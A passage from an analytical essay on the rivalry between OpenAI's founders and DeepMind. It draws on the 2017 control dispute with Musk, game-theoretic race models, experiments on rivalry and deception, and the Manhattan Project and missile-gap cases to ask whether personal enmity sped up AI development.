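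Image theory assumes that the two sides are separate peoples. Boulding pointed out that nations, unlike firms or churches, claim exclusive territory, so one can usually expand only at another's expense. But researchers can change employers, and two laboratories can use the same good idea at once. In February 2016 Brockman named the two leading scientists he most wanted to hire, and one was Alex Graves, whom he called "a DeepMind loyalist". He evidently saw Graves as a potential colleague, even though Graves worked for a rival.

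In the survey about the United States, respondents judged American citizens slightly less harshly than their government (averages of 2.75 for warmth and 3.61 for arrogance). Glick and colleagues took this to mean that people mostly extend their view of a government to its citizens. OpenAI's founders seem to have distinguished much more sharply between DeepMind and its scientists. They feared the company's success and its leader while trying to recruit its scientists.

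The laboratories also shared methods and made each other's work easier, which does not fit the usual image of an imperialist. Sutskever reported to Musk in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Six months later, Brockman cited DeepMind's AlphaGo as evidence that OpenAI's research plan was sound.

Their ideals also overlapped, since the leaders of both laboratories worried about unsafe AI and about one company controlling it. A rival with the same mission threatens a group differently than an opponent does, because it might carry out the mission in the group's place. In *Fear of Being Supplanted*, a study of rivalry within social movements, participants liked allies most and felt closest to them, followed by groups that might supplant their own, and then groups with opposing beliefs.

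This description probably fits how most people at OpenAI saw DeepMind better than any in image theory. They admired it, borrowed from it and wanted to overtake it. The description fits Musk's view less well. He suspected Hassabis of wanting to rule the world, and by Mallaby's account denounced him as an "evil genius".

Language like that can make cooperation harder. In a survey experiment, Ghosn and Bayram (2025, *The Cost of Dehumanization*) found that Americans were more likely to oppose working with a hostile country after politicians had described it in dehumanising terms. Although "evil genius" is insulting but not dehumanising, and employees know more about a competitor than most voters know about a foreign state, the effect on AI laboratories could be similar. OpenAI's founders later promised to merge with another organisation if it shared their values, and anyone who thought Hassabis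 was evil would not have believed that DeepMind met that condition.

Christopher Fettweis, a political scientist at Tulane University, argues in a discussion published by the Cato Institute that more exposure to adversaries can weaken enemy images. Musk had plenty of exposure to Hassabis, but their dinner before OpenAI's founding left Musk alarmed. One case cannot refute a general claim, and Fettweis was thinking mainly of adversaries who know little about each other. But contact helps only if the other person turns out to be less threatening than expected.

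### The email of 20 September 2017

OpenAI's leaders soon had to consider whether one of their own might become an AGI dictator. In August 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Zilis met Brockman and Sutskever on a weekend late that month and sent Musk a summary of their concerns. As she understood it, their one firm condition was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to give Musk nearly full control for the first two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. After that, they wanted a guarantee that power would be shared, whatever happened to the founders.

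Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company. The talks continued anyway. On 4 September Brockman told Zilis that Musk seemed unwilling to accept less than 50 to 60% of the shares.

On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would have the right to appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three more seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. His share of the seats would fall from 57% on a board of seven to 33% on a board of 12 and 25% on a board of 16. He called 25% his minimum comfort level, and wrote that if everyone else on the board was truly against his side, "we should probably lose".

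Musk's plan gave nobody the power to make him give up control, though he may well have intended to do so. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have blocked new directors and preserved his majority. His three colleagues could have blocked them too, but that would also have left him in control.

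A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They had been about to commit to the deal when they realised they had made a mistake. They told Musk that they badly wanted to work with him, and would give up their shares and make themselves "easily firable" to do so, but that the current structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but they replied that the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job.

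Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave would be their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. They then used his fear of Hassabis to argue against his plan. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create one. They therefore told Musk it would be a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could build a different one.

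They praised Altman's judgement but said they had not been able to trust it fully, because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, they said. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They did not suggest that he might become a dictator, and they credited him with standing up to Musk when they themselves had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control.

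They also criticised themselves, admitting that the prospect of making money in two or three years had influenced their decisions and that they had not been fully honest in the negotiation.

Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise he would be a fool who was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Fifty-one minutes later he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer available. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

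Musk did not respond to the argument about dictatorship. He may have thought it insincere, since he had suspected for weeks that Brockman and Sutskever really wanted a company of their own. They had just admitted that money had influenced them, which would have strengthened his suspicion. He may also have been tired of a long negotiation in which, as he saw it, the others kept changing their minds.

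The mirror image is better documented in this exchange than in anything between OpenAI and DeepMind, because both sides wrote down their views at the time. Sutskever and Brockman thought they were protecting the world from a man who wanted absolute control, while Musk thought he was protecting a charity and his own money from colleagues who wanted to get rich. Altman joined in two days later. According to Zilis, he had found Brockman and Sutskever "childish at times" and was taking ten days off to decide how far he could trust them. They had just told him that they could not fully trust him.

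### Whether they feared particular men or unchecked control

There are two ways to understand the email. One is that Sutskever and Brockman applied their image of a would-be dictator to one man after another, first to Hassabis when OpenAI was competing with DeepMind, then to Musk when they were competing with him for control. They were also beginning to doubt Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* emphasises this personal side, particularly the doubts about Altman.

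Some details support this reading. Musk's wish to be chief executive had an innocent explanation, because many founders think a company needs one clear leader. Sutskever and Brockman inferred from his wish that he would hold on to absolute control years later, when the company was close to AGI. That is a large inference, and people who already had an image of a dictator in mind would make it more easily.

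They may instead have feared anyone having sole control of AGI. On this reading, Hassabis and Musk were simply the two people most likely to get it. The wording of the email mostly supports this. They accepted that Musk did not want to control AGI, but worried that he would change his mind "despite current intent to the contrary". Someone with an enemy image of Musk would have assumed that he already wanted control.

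The timing supports it too. They had told Zilis more than three weeks before the final quarrel that nobody should have absolute control, so they did not invent the principle for that quarrel. Musk's proposed board really would have let him stay in charge.

Their remark about Hassabis is harder to interpret. They gave no reason for thinking he might become a dictator and described no structure at DeepMind that would allow it. They may have sincerely shared Musk's fear. But people often start an argument from something the other person already believes, and Musk's fear of Hassabis was the obvious choice. If they were agreeing with him only to persuade him, the email is weak evidence of what they thought of Hassabis.

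Sutskever and Brockman stood to gain power if Musk gave some up, so their argument might also have been a bargaining tactic. But they had offered to give up their own shares and control, and they knew that the email might drive him away. They wrote that they had kept quiet until then because they were afraid of losing him. Their willingness to take that risk makes it more likely that they meant what they said.

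Further evidence could separate the two main readings:

| Test | If they feared particular men | If they feared unchecked control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would they give someone they trusted the powers they refused Musk? | Yes | No | They proposed that nobody should have them |
| Would they accept a leader they distrusted if a board could remove him? | Probably not | Yes | They worked under Altman in that arrangement from 2019 |
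| How would they react if DeepMind became independent of Google? | With more alarm, because Hassabis would gain power | It would depend on who could overrule him | None in the released emails |

Altman's case is the most informative. In March 2019, eighteen months after questioning his motives, Brockman and Sutskever helped to launch OpenAI's capped-profit company with Altman as chief executive. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only three of the board's eight members worked at OpenAI, and only a minority could hold a financial stake. People who feared unchecked control would have wanted these limits. But Brockman and Sutskever may have come to trust Altman by then, in which case the arrangement is weak evidence of such fear.

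In November 2023 Sutskever used the power that this structure gave him and joined the board majority that dismissed Altman. Altman was back within days, after most of the staff and the main investors supported him. Sutskever had learned a great deal about Altman in six years, so his vote does not show what he thought in 2017. But the episode does show why someone whose real concern is unchecked control may still care about a leader's character, because a board's legal power to remove a leader may not be enough if the staff and investors refuse to go on without him.

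The two fears can also coexist. Sutskever and Brockman might have objected to anyone having absolute control, and objected more strongly after watching Musk negotiate for it. On the available evidence, their main concern was probably unchecked control, which Musk's behaviour seems to have turned from an abstract worry into an urgent one.

### The meeting at SpaceX and DeepMind's view of OpenAI

According to Mallaby, Hassabis was distrustful too, because he felt that Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard at the August 2015 safety board meeting at SpaceX to help start OpenAI four months later.

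The founding emails partly contradict this. Altman had proposed the laboratory to Musk that May. On 24 June he sent a detailed plan, and Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". The meeting therefore cannot have given Musk the idea. He may still have learned things there that made him more determined or helped him compete.

In another respect, the dates strengthen Hassabis's complaint. Musk had already agreed to help create a competitor when he heard DeepMind's confidential plans. Unless Musk had told him, Hassabis was unknowingly sharing information with a rival. Musk could reply that the safety board was supposed to protect the public, not DeepMind, and that what he heard there convinced him the public needed more protection. No public record from 2015 shows whether he told Hassabis or exactly what he heard.

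Hassabis's sense of betrayal came from something Musk had done, not from assumptions about him, so this kind of grievance is not an enemy image. It would have become one if Hassabis had gone on to assume, without evidence, that everyone at OpenAI was acting in bad faith.

Only three weeks after OpenAI's launch, he sent Musk a friendly warning about open-sourcing that did not mention the meeting or accuse anyone of betrayal. This suggests he was less angry at the time than he later said. He may have been hiding his anger to persuade Musk, or his memory of it may have grown stronger in the years before he talked to Mallaby.

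Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind also looked down on OpenAI, dismissing its work as engineering that relied on brute force instead of intelligence. In image theory, a threat with less power and lower standing is called a rogue. If DeepMind's leaders saw OpenAI this way, as a reckless upstart, the two laboratories did not hold mirror images of each other, at least in their early years, because OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as a giant that wanted to dominate.

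Hassabis on one side, and Musk and Altman on the other, could each see themselves as protecting the world from what the other side was doing. By Hassabis's reasoning, the safest plan was a single project without a race, and Musk and Altman had destroyed it by starting a second laboratory. Musk and Altman thought that a single project was the danger and a second laboratory was the remedy.

Boulding distinguished real incompatibility, where one side can achieve its aims only if the other fails, from illusory incompatibility, where both could get what they really want but a misunderstanding prevents it. This dispute had elements of both. The world could not have both a single AGI project and several independent ones. But the people behind these plans all wanted to keep any one company from controlling AGI, and a joint project under a board that neither Google nor Musk controlled might have satisfied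 everyone. Google would have had to give up control of a laboratory it had paid for, which it later refused to do.

The two sides' images of each other became more alike as OpenAI grew stronger. In December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war" over recruits. In 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Each man spoke as though the other side had started it. By 2023 the laboratories were closer in power, so Hassabis's image of OpenAI had moved from a rogue towards an enemy. But executives often talk about competition as war, and ChatGPT did threaten Google's business, so Hassabis could have been alarmed without having a distorted image of OpenAI.

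It is hard to judge whether Hassabis saw OpenAI as the aggressor from the start, because most public evidence of his view comes from interviews years later. Messages between him and his colleagues in the weeks after OpenAI's launch would be much better evidence of a mirror image.

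## How a judgement about a rival can speed up a race

Hassabis and Musk could each regard the other as the aggressor, but a founder's opinion of a rival affects a race only if it changes what somebody does. It may lead someone to found a laboratory that would not otherwise have existed. It may also lead an existing laboratory to spend more on researchers and computers, release its products sooner, or take less care over safety, for instance by testing a system for two weeks instead of two months.

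Acceleration means a change in any of these from what would have happened otherwise. One can change without the others. A laboratory can spend heavily on recruits who produce nothing for years. It can also cut its testing but keep the original release date, and use the saved time to make the system more capable. Extra spending could even make the race less dangerous if it goes to safety research.

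### The security dilemma and the spiral

A security dilemma arises when one side cannot make itself safer without making the other side less safe. A country that builds missiles only to deter an attack cannot prove that this is their only purpose, so its neighbour may see them as a threat and build missiles too. The first country then takes its neighbour's missiles as evidence that it was right to worry, and builds more.

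In his 1976 book, Jervis contrasted this spiral model with a deterrence model. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, and their fear of each other causes the conflict, so each should try to reassure the other. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so firmness works better than concessions, which encourage it. The usual examples are the arms race before the First World War for a spiral and the appeasement of Hitler for failed deterrence.

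Whether advice based on each model is good depends on whether the model's assumption about the rival is true. Frightened rivals are often hard to distinguish from greedy ones because both arm themselves, but costly signals, such as Gorbachev's troop cuts, can help.

A laboratory's best choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. In a simple game, two laboratories each choose whether to be careful or to rush. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. A laboratory that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 4*p* from being careful and 2 + *p* from rushing, so it should be careful only if *p* is above two thirds.

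Suppose a laboratory starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that its rival will be careful. Then someone persuades its founder that the rival's founder is ruthless, and the estimate drops to 50%. The laboratory now rushes, the rival sees this and rushes too, and both get a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Each can also point to the other's haste as proof that it was right. Reassurance would have prevented this, because both laboratories preferred to be careful together.

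If the rival instead gets 5, not 3, from rushing past a careful competitor, it will rush no matter what it expects the other laboratory to do, so reassurance won't stop it. A threat to rush in return might, because the rival would then get 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both were careful. But the rival would have to believe the threat, and the threatening laboratory would have to notice the rushing in time to respond.

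*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to be careful together, and most correspond to numbers in this game. The first is high trust, which raises *p*. The others are that companies gain a lot from mutual care, lose a lot if everyone rushes, gain little by exploiting a careful competitor, and do not lose too much by being careful alone. If a company that was careful alone got 1 instead of 0, for example, the trust it needed would fall from two thirds to one half. A founder who thinks the worst of a rival therefore does less damage when being careful alone is not ruinous.

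The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, were analysing a pessimistic case in which being first brings a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that being first may not bring one, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. That company then has less reason to rush, whatever it thinks of the leader. The three also point out that AI development may be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finish line.

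AI laboratories have particular trouble reassuring one another because outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory intends to use a large computer cluster to run safety experiments or to train a more powerful model. A laboratory founded to restrain a dangerous competitor will look to that competitor like one more entrant in the race. Its entry can therefore start a spiral in which laboratories spend more, release models sooner and take less care.

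Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar argument about countries. Many Americans believe that the United States is racing China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing, at least judging by its public behaviour, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if this American view becomes established. They add that much of the lobbying for this view comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in it. A government racing in secret might look much the same from outside, so the evidence about China is uncertain.

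Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded instead in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and the leader could use part of that lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before it fell too far behind, and that an American government might not use any of its lead for safety. Much of the disagreement is about whether the leader would slow down.

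### Enmity and care in a two-team race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how hostility between teams affects the care they take. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by taking more risk. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

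A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety level then depends on when the follower would be willing to undercut it:

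- To win, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It then expects a value of about *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It will therefore undercut the leader if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader would lose the race if it were safer than Δ/*e*, and it has no reason to be less safe. It therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. For example, if Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by dropping its safety to 0.3, for an expected value of 0.3. Letting the leader win also has an expected value of 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so the follower gains nothing by undercutting.

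The table keeps the lead at 0.2 and varies only the enmity.

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 80% |

Raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the chance of disaster more than raising it from 0.4 to 1, which takes the chance from 50% to 80%. When the lead is narrow, two teams that only moderately dislike the idea of each other's victory can already be in serious danger.

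These percentages depend on assumptions such as a direct trade-off between safety and speed, and on both teams knowing exactly how dangerous their choices are. They are therefore not forecasts for real laboratories, though the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Enmity in the model depends on what a team believes about its rival, so a false belief has the same effect as a true one. Suppose the follower would put enmity at 0.4 if it knew the leader well, but puts it at 1 because it wrongly believes the leader wants to be a dictator. If the leader knows how the follower feels, the leader must cut its own safety from 0.5 to 0.2 to stay ahead. The false belief then adds 30 percentage points to the chance of disaster, although the leader's aims are no worse than before. If the leader really would become a dictator, the follower might be right to accept the same extra risk.

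Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation also works if only one team misjudges the other's enmity. If the follower's enmity is 0.4 and the leader wrongly believes it is 1, the leader still cuts its safety to 0.2. The leader then takes a large risk to beat a competitor that would not have undercut it. A founder can therefore make a race more dangerous without hating anyone, by overestimating how much a rival hates him.

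Overestimating a rival's capability is dangerous for the same reason. If enmity is 0.4, a leader who is 0.2 ahead but believes the lead is only 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%. Musk's rule of always overestimating competitors would therefore make disaster more likely in this model, at least if the laboratory following it was ahead. But OpenAI thought it was far behind when he recommended the rule.

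A larger lead reduces the risk of disaster, which partly supports Aschenbrenner. With enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. But the model takes each team's capability as given and leaves out the effort to gain a lead, to which a rival would probably respond in practice.

New entrants usually raise the chance of disaster, because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two teams. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers.

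More laboratories also mean more chances for someone to make a mistake. When several developers judge separately whether a system is safe, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everybody. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous system is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 19% with two developers and 41% with five, even if they all like each other.

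The model does not represent time. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable team always wins, and the level of enmity changes only the chance of disaster. The result is therefore about how careful the teams are with safety, not whether they enter the race, how much they spend or when they release a product. A laboratory that skips tests will often release its product sooner, but that is a separate claim about how laboratories work.

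### Whether it helps to know how strong a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams usually take more risk when they know more about capabilities. They compared three situations, in which teams know no one's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The highest possible capability measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

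| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The chance of disaster is lowest in every row when nobody knows anything. A team that cannot tell whether the race is close has less reason to gamble, while a leader who can see a competitor just behind has to cut its safety. But in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, full information is safer than letting each team know only its own capability, so more information does not always increase the danger.

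The model covers information about capabilities. Information about intentions could have the opposite effect, so the model does not show that laboratories should know as little as possible about one another. A follower who learned that the leader was not a would-be dictator would feel less enmity, and the leader could then be more careful. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development and opening it to more oversight. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

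Not knowing a rival's capabilities can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries might each expect to win a war and be more willing to fight one. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cite more recent models of technology races in which both uncertainty and information can encourage risky deployment. Whether more openness is safer probably depends on how hostile the competitors already are and what they reveal.

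### Strangers in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han also tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online, paired them with strangers, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points.

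Each Unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback. A winner who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers' main prediction, registered in advance, was that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, also did not predict their choices.

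The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants tended to match their opponents' previous choices. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This resembles a spiral, although the study cannot establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

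The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

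The players also had no history together and no reason to fear each other's victory. Every pair faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. An Unsafe choice could harm only the person who made it. The study is therefore useful evidence about copying a competitor in a race, but it does not test whether a personal judgement about that competitor makes people less careful.

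### Personal rivalry, effort and cheating

Psychologists who study rivalry define it as a relationship between particular competitors that makes beating each other matter more than the prize alone would justify. According to Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw's *The Psychology of Rivalry*, it exists in the competitor's mind and can be one-sided. It tends to develop between competitors who are similar, compete often and finish close together. The AI founders were similar in many ways and repeatedly competed for the same researchers, so rivalries were likely to develop between them.

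Rivalry seems to make people try harder. Gavin Kilduff, a psychologist at New York University, studied 82 runners and found that they ran about 4.92 seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Rivalry*. He identified likely rivals from the runners' similarities and past races. An outside psychologist cautioned in Science News' *To do your best, find a rival* that this link did not quite prove that the rival caused the extra speed.

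Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2026), in *When Rivalry Backfires*, had stronger causal evidence because they studied 16,846 programmers in contests that assigned competitors to groups at random. A programmer in a group with one standard deviation more rivalry scored about 4.3 points higher, which is only 2% of the average score of 214.5. Rivalry lowered the scores of less skilled programmers and of those in danger of losing their status on the site.

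If the same pattern holds in AI, rivalry would make a strong laboratory slightly faster and could hold back a weak one, or one afraid of losing its position. But unlike the contests, AI research has no fixed duration or clear right answers, and a founder can respond to a rival by hiring more people as well as by working harder.

*Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) reports four studies and finds a much larger effect of rivalry on conduct. The table compares behaviour towards rivals with behaviour towards other competitors. The effect size *d* is the difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The samples leave out participants whom the researchers excluded for suspecting a deception.

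| Setting | Sample | Measure | Rivals | Other competitors | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian football | 2,788 matches | Yellow cards per match | 6.03 | 4.25 | 0.91 |
| Game between universities | 65 students | Lied to gain money | 50% | 12% | 1.09 |
| Online negotiation | 88 adults | Deceived the buyer | 56% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Imagined negotiation | 160 adults | Willingness to use dubious tactics (1 to 7) | 3.35 | 2.89 | 0.43 |

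In the football study, rivals were teams from the same city. Players received more cards in those matches even after the researchers allowed for the teams' league positions, crowd size and the referee's habits. Referees may still have been stricter in matches where they expected trouble.

The researchers told Ohio State University students that their opponent came from either the University of Michigan, their university's great rival, or a university that was not a rival. The students could earn an extra 40 cents by lying. The difference in lying between the two groups was large, but so few students took part that its size is very uncertain. The students' dislike of the other university did not explain the difference.

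In both negotiations, participants played a car dealer selling used repair equipment. Those who faced a rival were more likely to mislead the buyer indirectly, for instance by calling a modest offer "very strong", but no more likely to lie about a specific figure. A comparable effect at an AI laboratory might be an exaggerated claim about a product's safety rather than a fabrication.

The last study also included a group of 83 people who imagined negotiating with an acquaintance. About 47% of those facing a rival used deception, compared with 25% of those facing another competitor and 19% of those facing an acquaintance. Personal rivalry made people more deceptive, but competition by itself did not clearly do so, since the difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

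Compared with people facing another competitor, people facing a rival said that their self-worth and status depended more on the result and that they were more focused on winning. In the researchers' analysis, these feelings accounted for the extra deception. Fear does not seem to have been the reason, since people facing a rival did not find the negotiation more threatening.

The study supports the idea that rivalry can weaken a person's scruples, but it offers no support for the separate claim that fear of a rival does so. The distinction matters for the AI founders because someone can want to beat a rival without thinking the rival dangerous. However, the study was a poor test of the claim about fear, since an imagined sale of garage equipment is not very frightening. Someone who believes that a competitor might become a dictator could react differently.

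A founder may not have to meet a rival to feel these effects. Kilduff and a co-author suggest that reading a news article about a rival company may be enough to put someone in a "win at all costs" frame of mind. In *We Take More Risks When We Compete Against Rivals*, Kilduff, To and colleagues suggest that technology companies could deliberately use rivalry to encourage bold decisions. A company whose product might harm everyone has less reason to follow this advice than one whose failures hurt only itself.

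### From founders to firms

None of these experiments involved an AI company, and Kilduff and colleagues say that researchers still need to test their results on firms. There is reason to expect some carry-over, because a few people usually set a firm's strategy and their feelings can affect what it does. For example, *The Psychology of Rivalry* reports that Boston Scientific overpaid for the medical device company Guidant, largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. This is only one case, and companies also overpay for acquisitions without any rivalry.

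A board can restrain a founder. Kilduff and colleagues recommend that boards guard against rivalry by relying on objective data and asking outsiders for advice. But directors may share the founder's view of the rival, or learn about the rival mainly from the founder. Investors may refuse to fund a personal feud, or they may demand faster releases for commercial reasons when the founder would rather wait.

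How much one person's judgement matters therefore depends on how many other people have to agree.

| Kind of acceleration | Who usually has to agree | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A founder and a few backers | Fear of an existing laboratory |
| Spending | Investors or a parent company | A spiral; overestimating a rival; a bidding war |
| Earlier releases | Executives and engineers | A spiral; greater effort against a rival |
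| Less care over safety | Executives, safety staff and sometimes the board | Enmity; copying a rival; a stronger focus on winning |

Personal fear should be more likely to lead a rich founder to start a laboratory than to change a large company's release dates. The founder needs few people's permission, while hundreds of people influence the company's schedule.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games about advanced AI in which people played companies and governments. The teams playing technology firms generally ended up racing each other. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. The players were only acting these roles, so history between real founders cannot have caused this behaviour. This suggests that the situation alone can make firms less careful,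 although the organisers designed the game to resemble a race and based their account partly on memory.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice raced against a rival that turned out not to be ahead. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had helped write, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. The letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists.

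The American project cost about $2 billion. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, because its officials did not expect to have one in time to affect the war. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German programme was far behind.

The fear of a German bomb was therefore mistaken by 1942, but it had been reasonable in 1939. It helped cause entry into the race and spending on it. It may also have made the work less careful. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago, because a labour dispute had delayed the site outside the city. Fermi had calculated that the reactor would be safe, and it was, but a team under less pressure might have waited for the other site.

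The project continued after its original reason disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and used two against Japan in August. By then the war with Japan, the money already spent and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union had given the government other reasons to finish.

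The second case began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles, and American intelligence warned that by the early 1960s he might have as many as 500 that could reach the United States. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States already had.

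The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the build-up, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But the government made many of its decisions after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. The air force wanted even more missiles, and Congress was unlikely to accept far fewer. The false belief in a gap probably made the build-up larger, but it was not the only cause.

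The Soviet Union then had a real gap to worry about. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to close it, and his successors built more than a thousand long-range missiles. This resembles a spiral, but Khrushchev had helped to start it by exaggerating Soviet strength. Founders who exaggerate their progress to attract investors could alarm their competitors in the same way.

Both examples are one-sided, since they are famous partly because the rival was behind. British fears of German rearmament in the 1930s were largely correct, and a slower response would have been worse. Judging the Manhattan Project only by what the Allies learned in 1944 also ignores the risk they faced in 1939. A small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first could have justified a very large effort.

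Unlike governments at war, AI laboratories sell products, so they would compete for customers even if each knew exactly how far the others had got. They can also see much of what a competitor has achieved once it releases something, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, whereas the United States needed spies and satellites. But the founders had no agreed test for AGI, while it was clear what an atomic bomb or a missile was. A laboratory that feared a rival was about to build AGI might therefore never find evidence like the papers in Strasbourg.

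## Did fear of DeepMind speed up the race from 2015 to 2019?

Musk has described OpenAI as a response to a threat from one man, Larry Page, much as the Manhattan Project was started partly out of fear of a German bomb. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told jurors in April 2026, as reported in Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). The word means someone who favours humans over digital life.

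For a personal fear like this to have sped up the race, four things must be true:

1. The founders feared Hassabis or Page personally.
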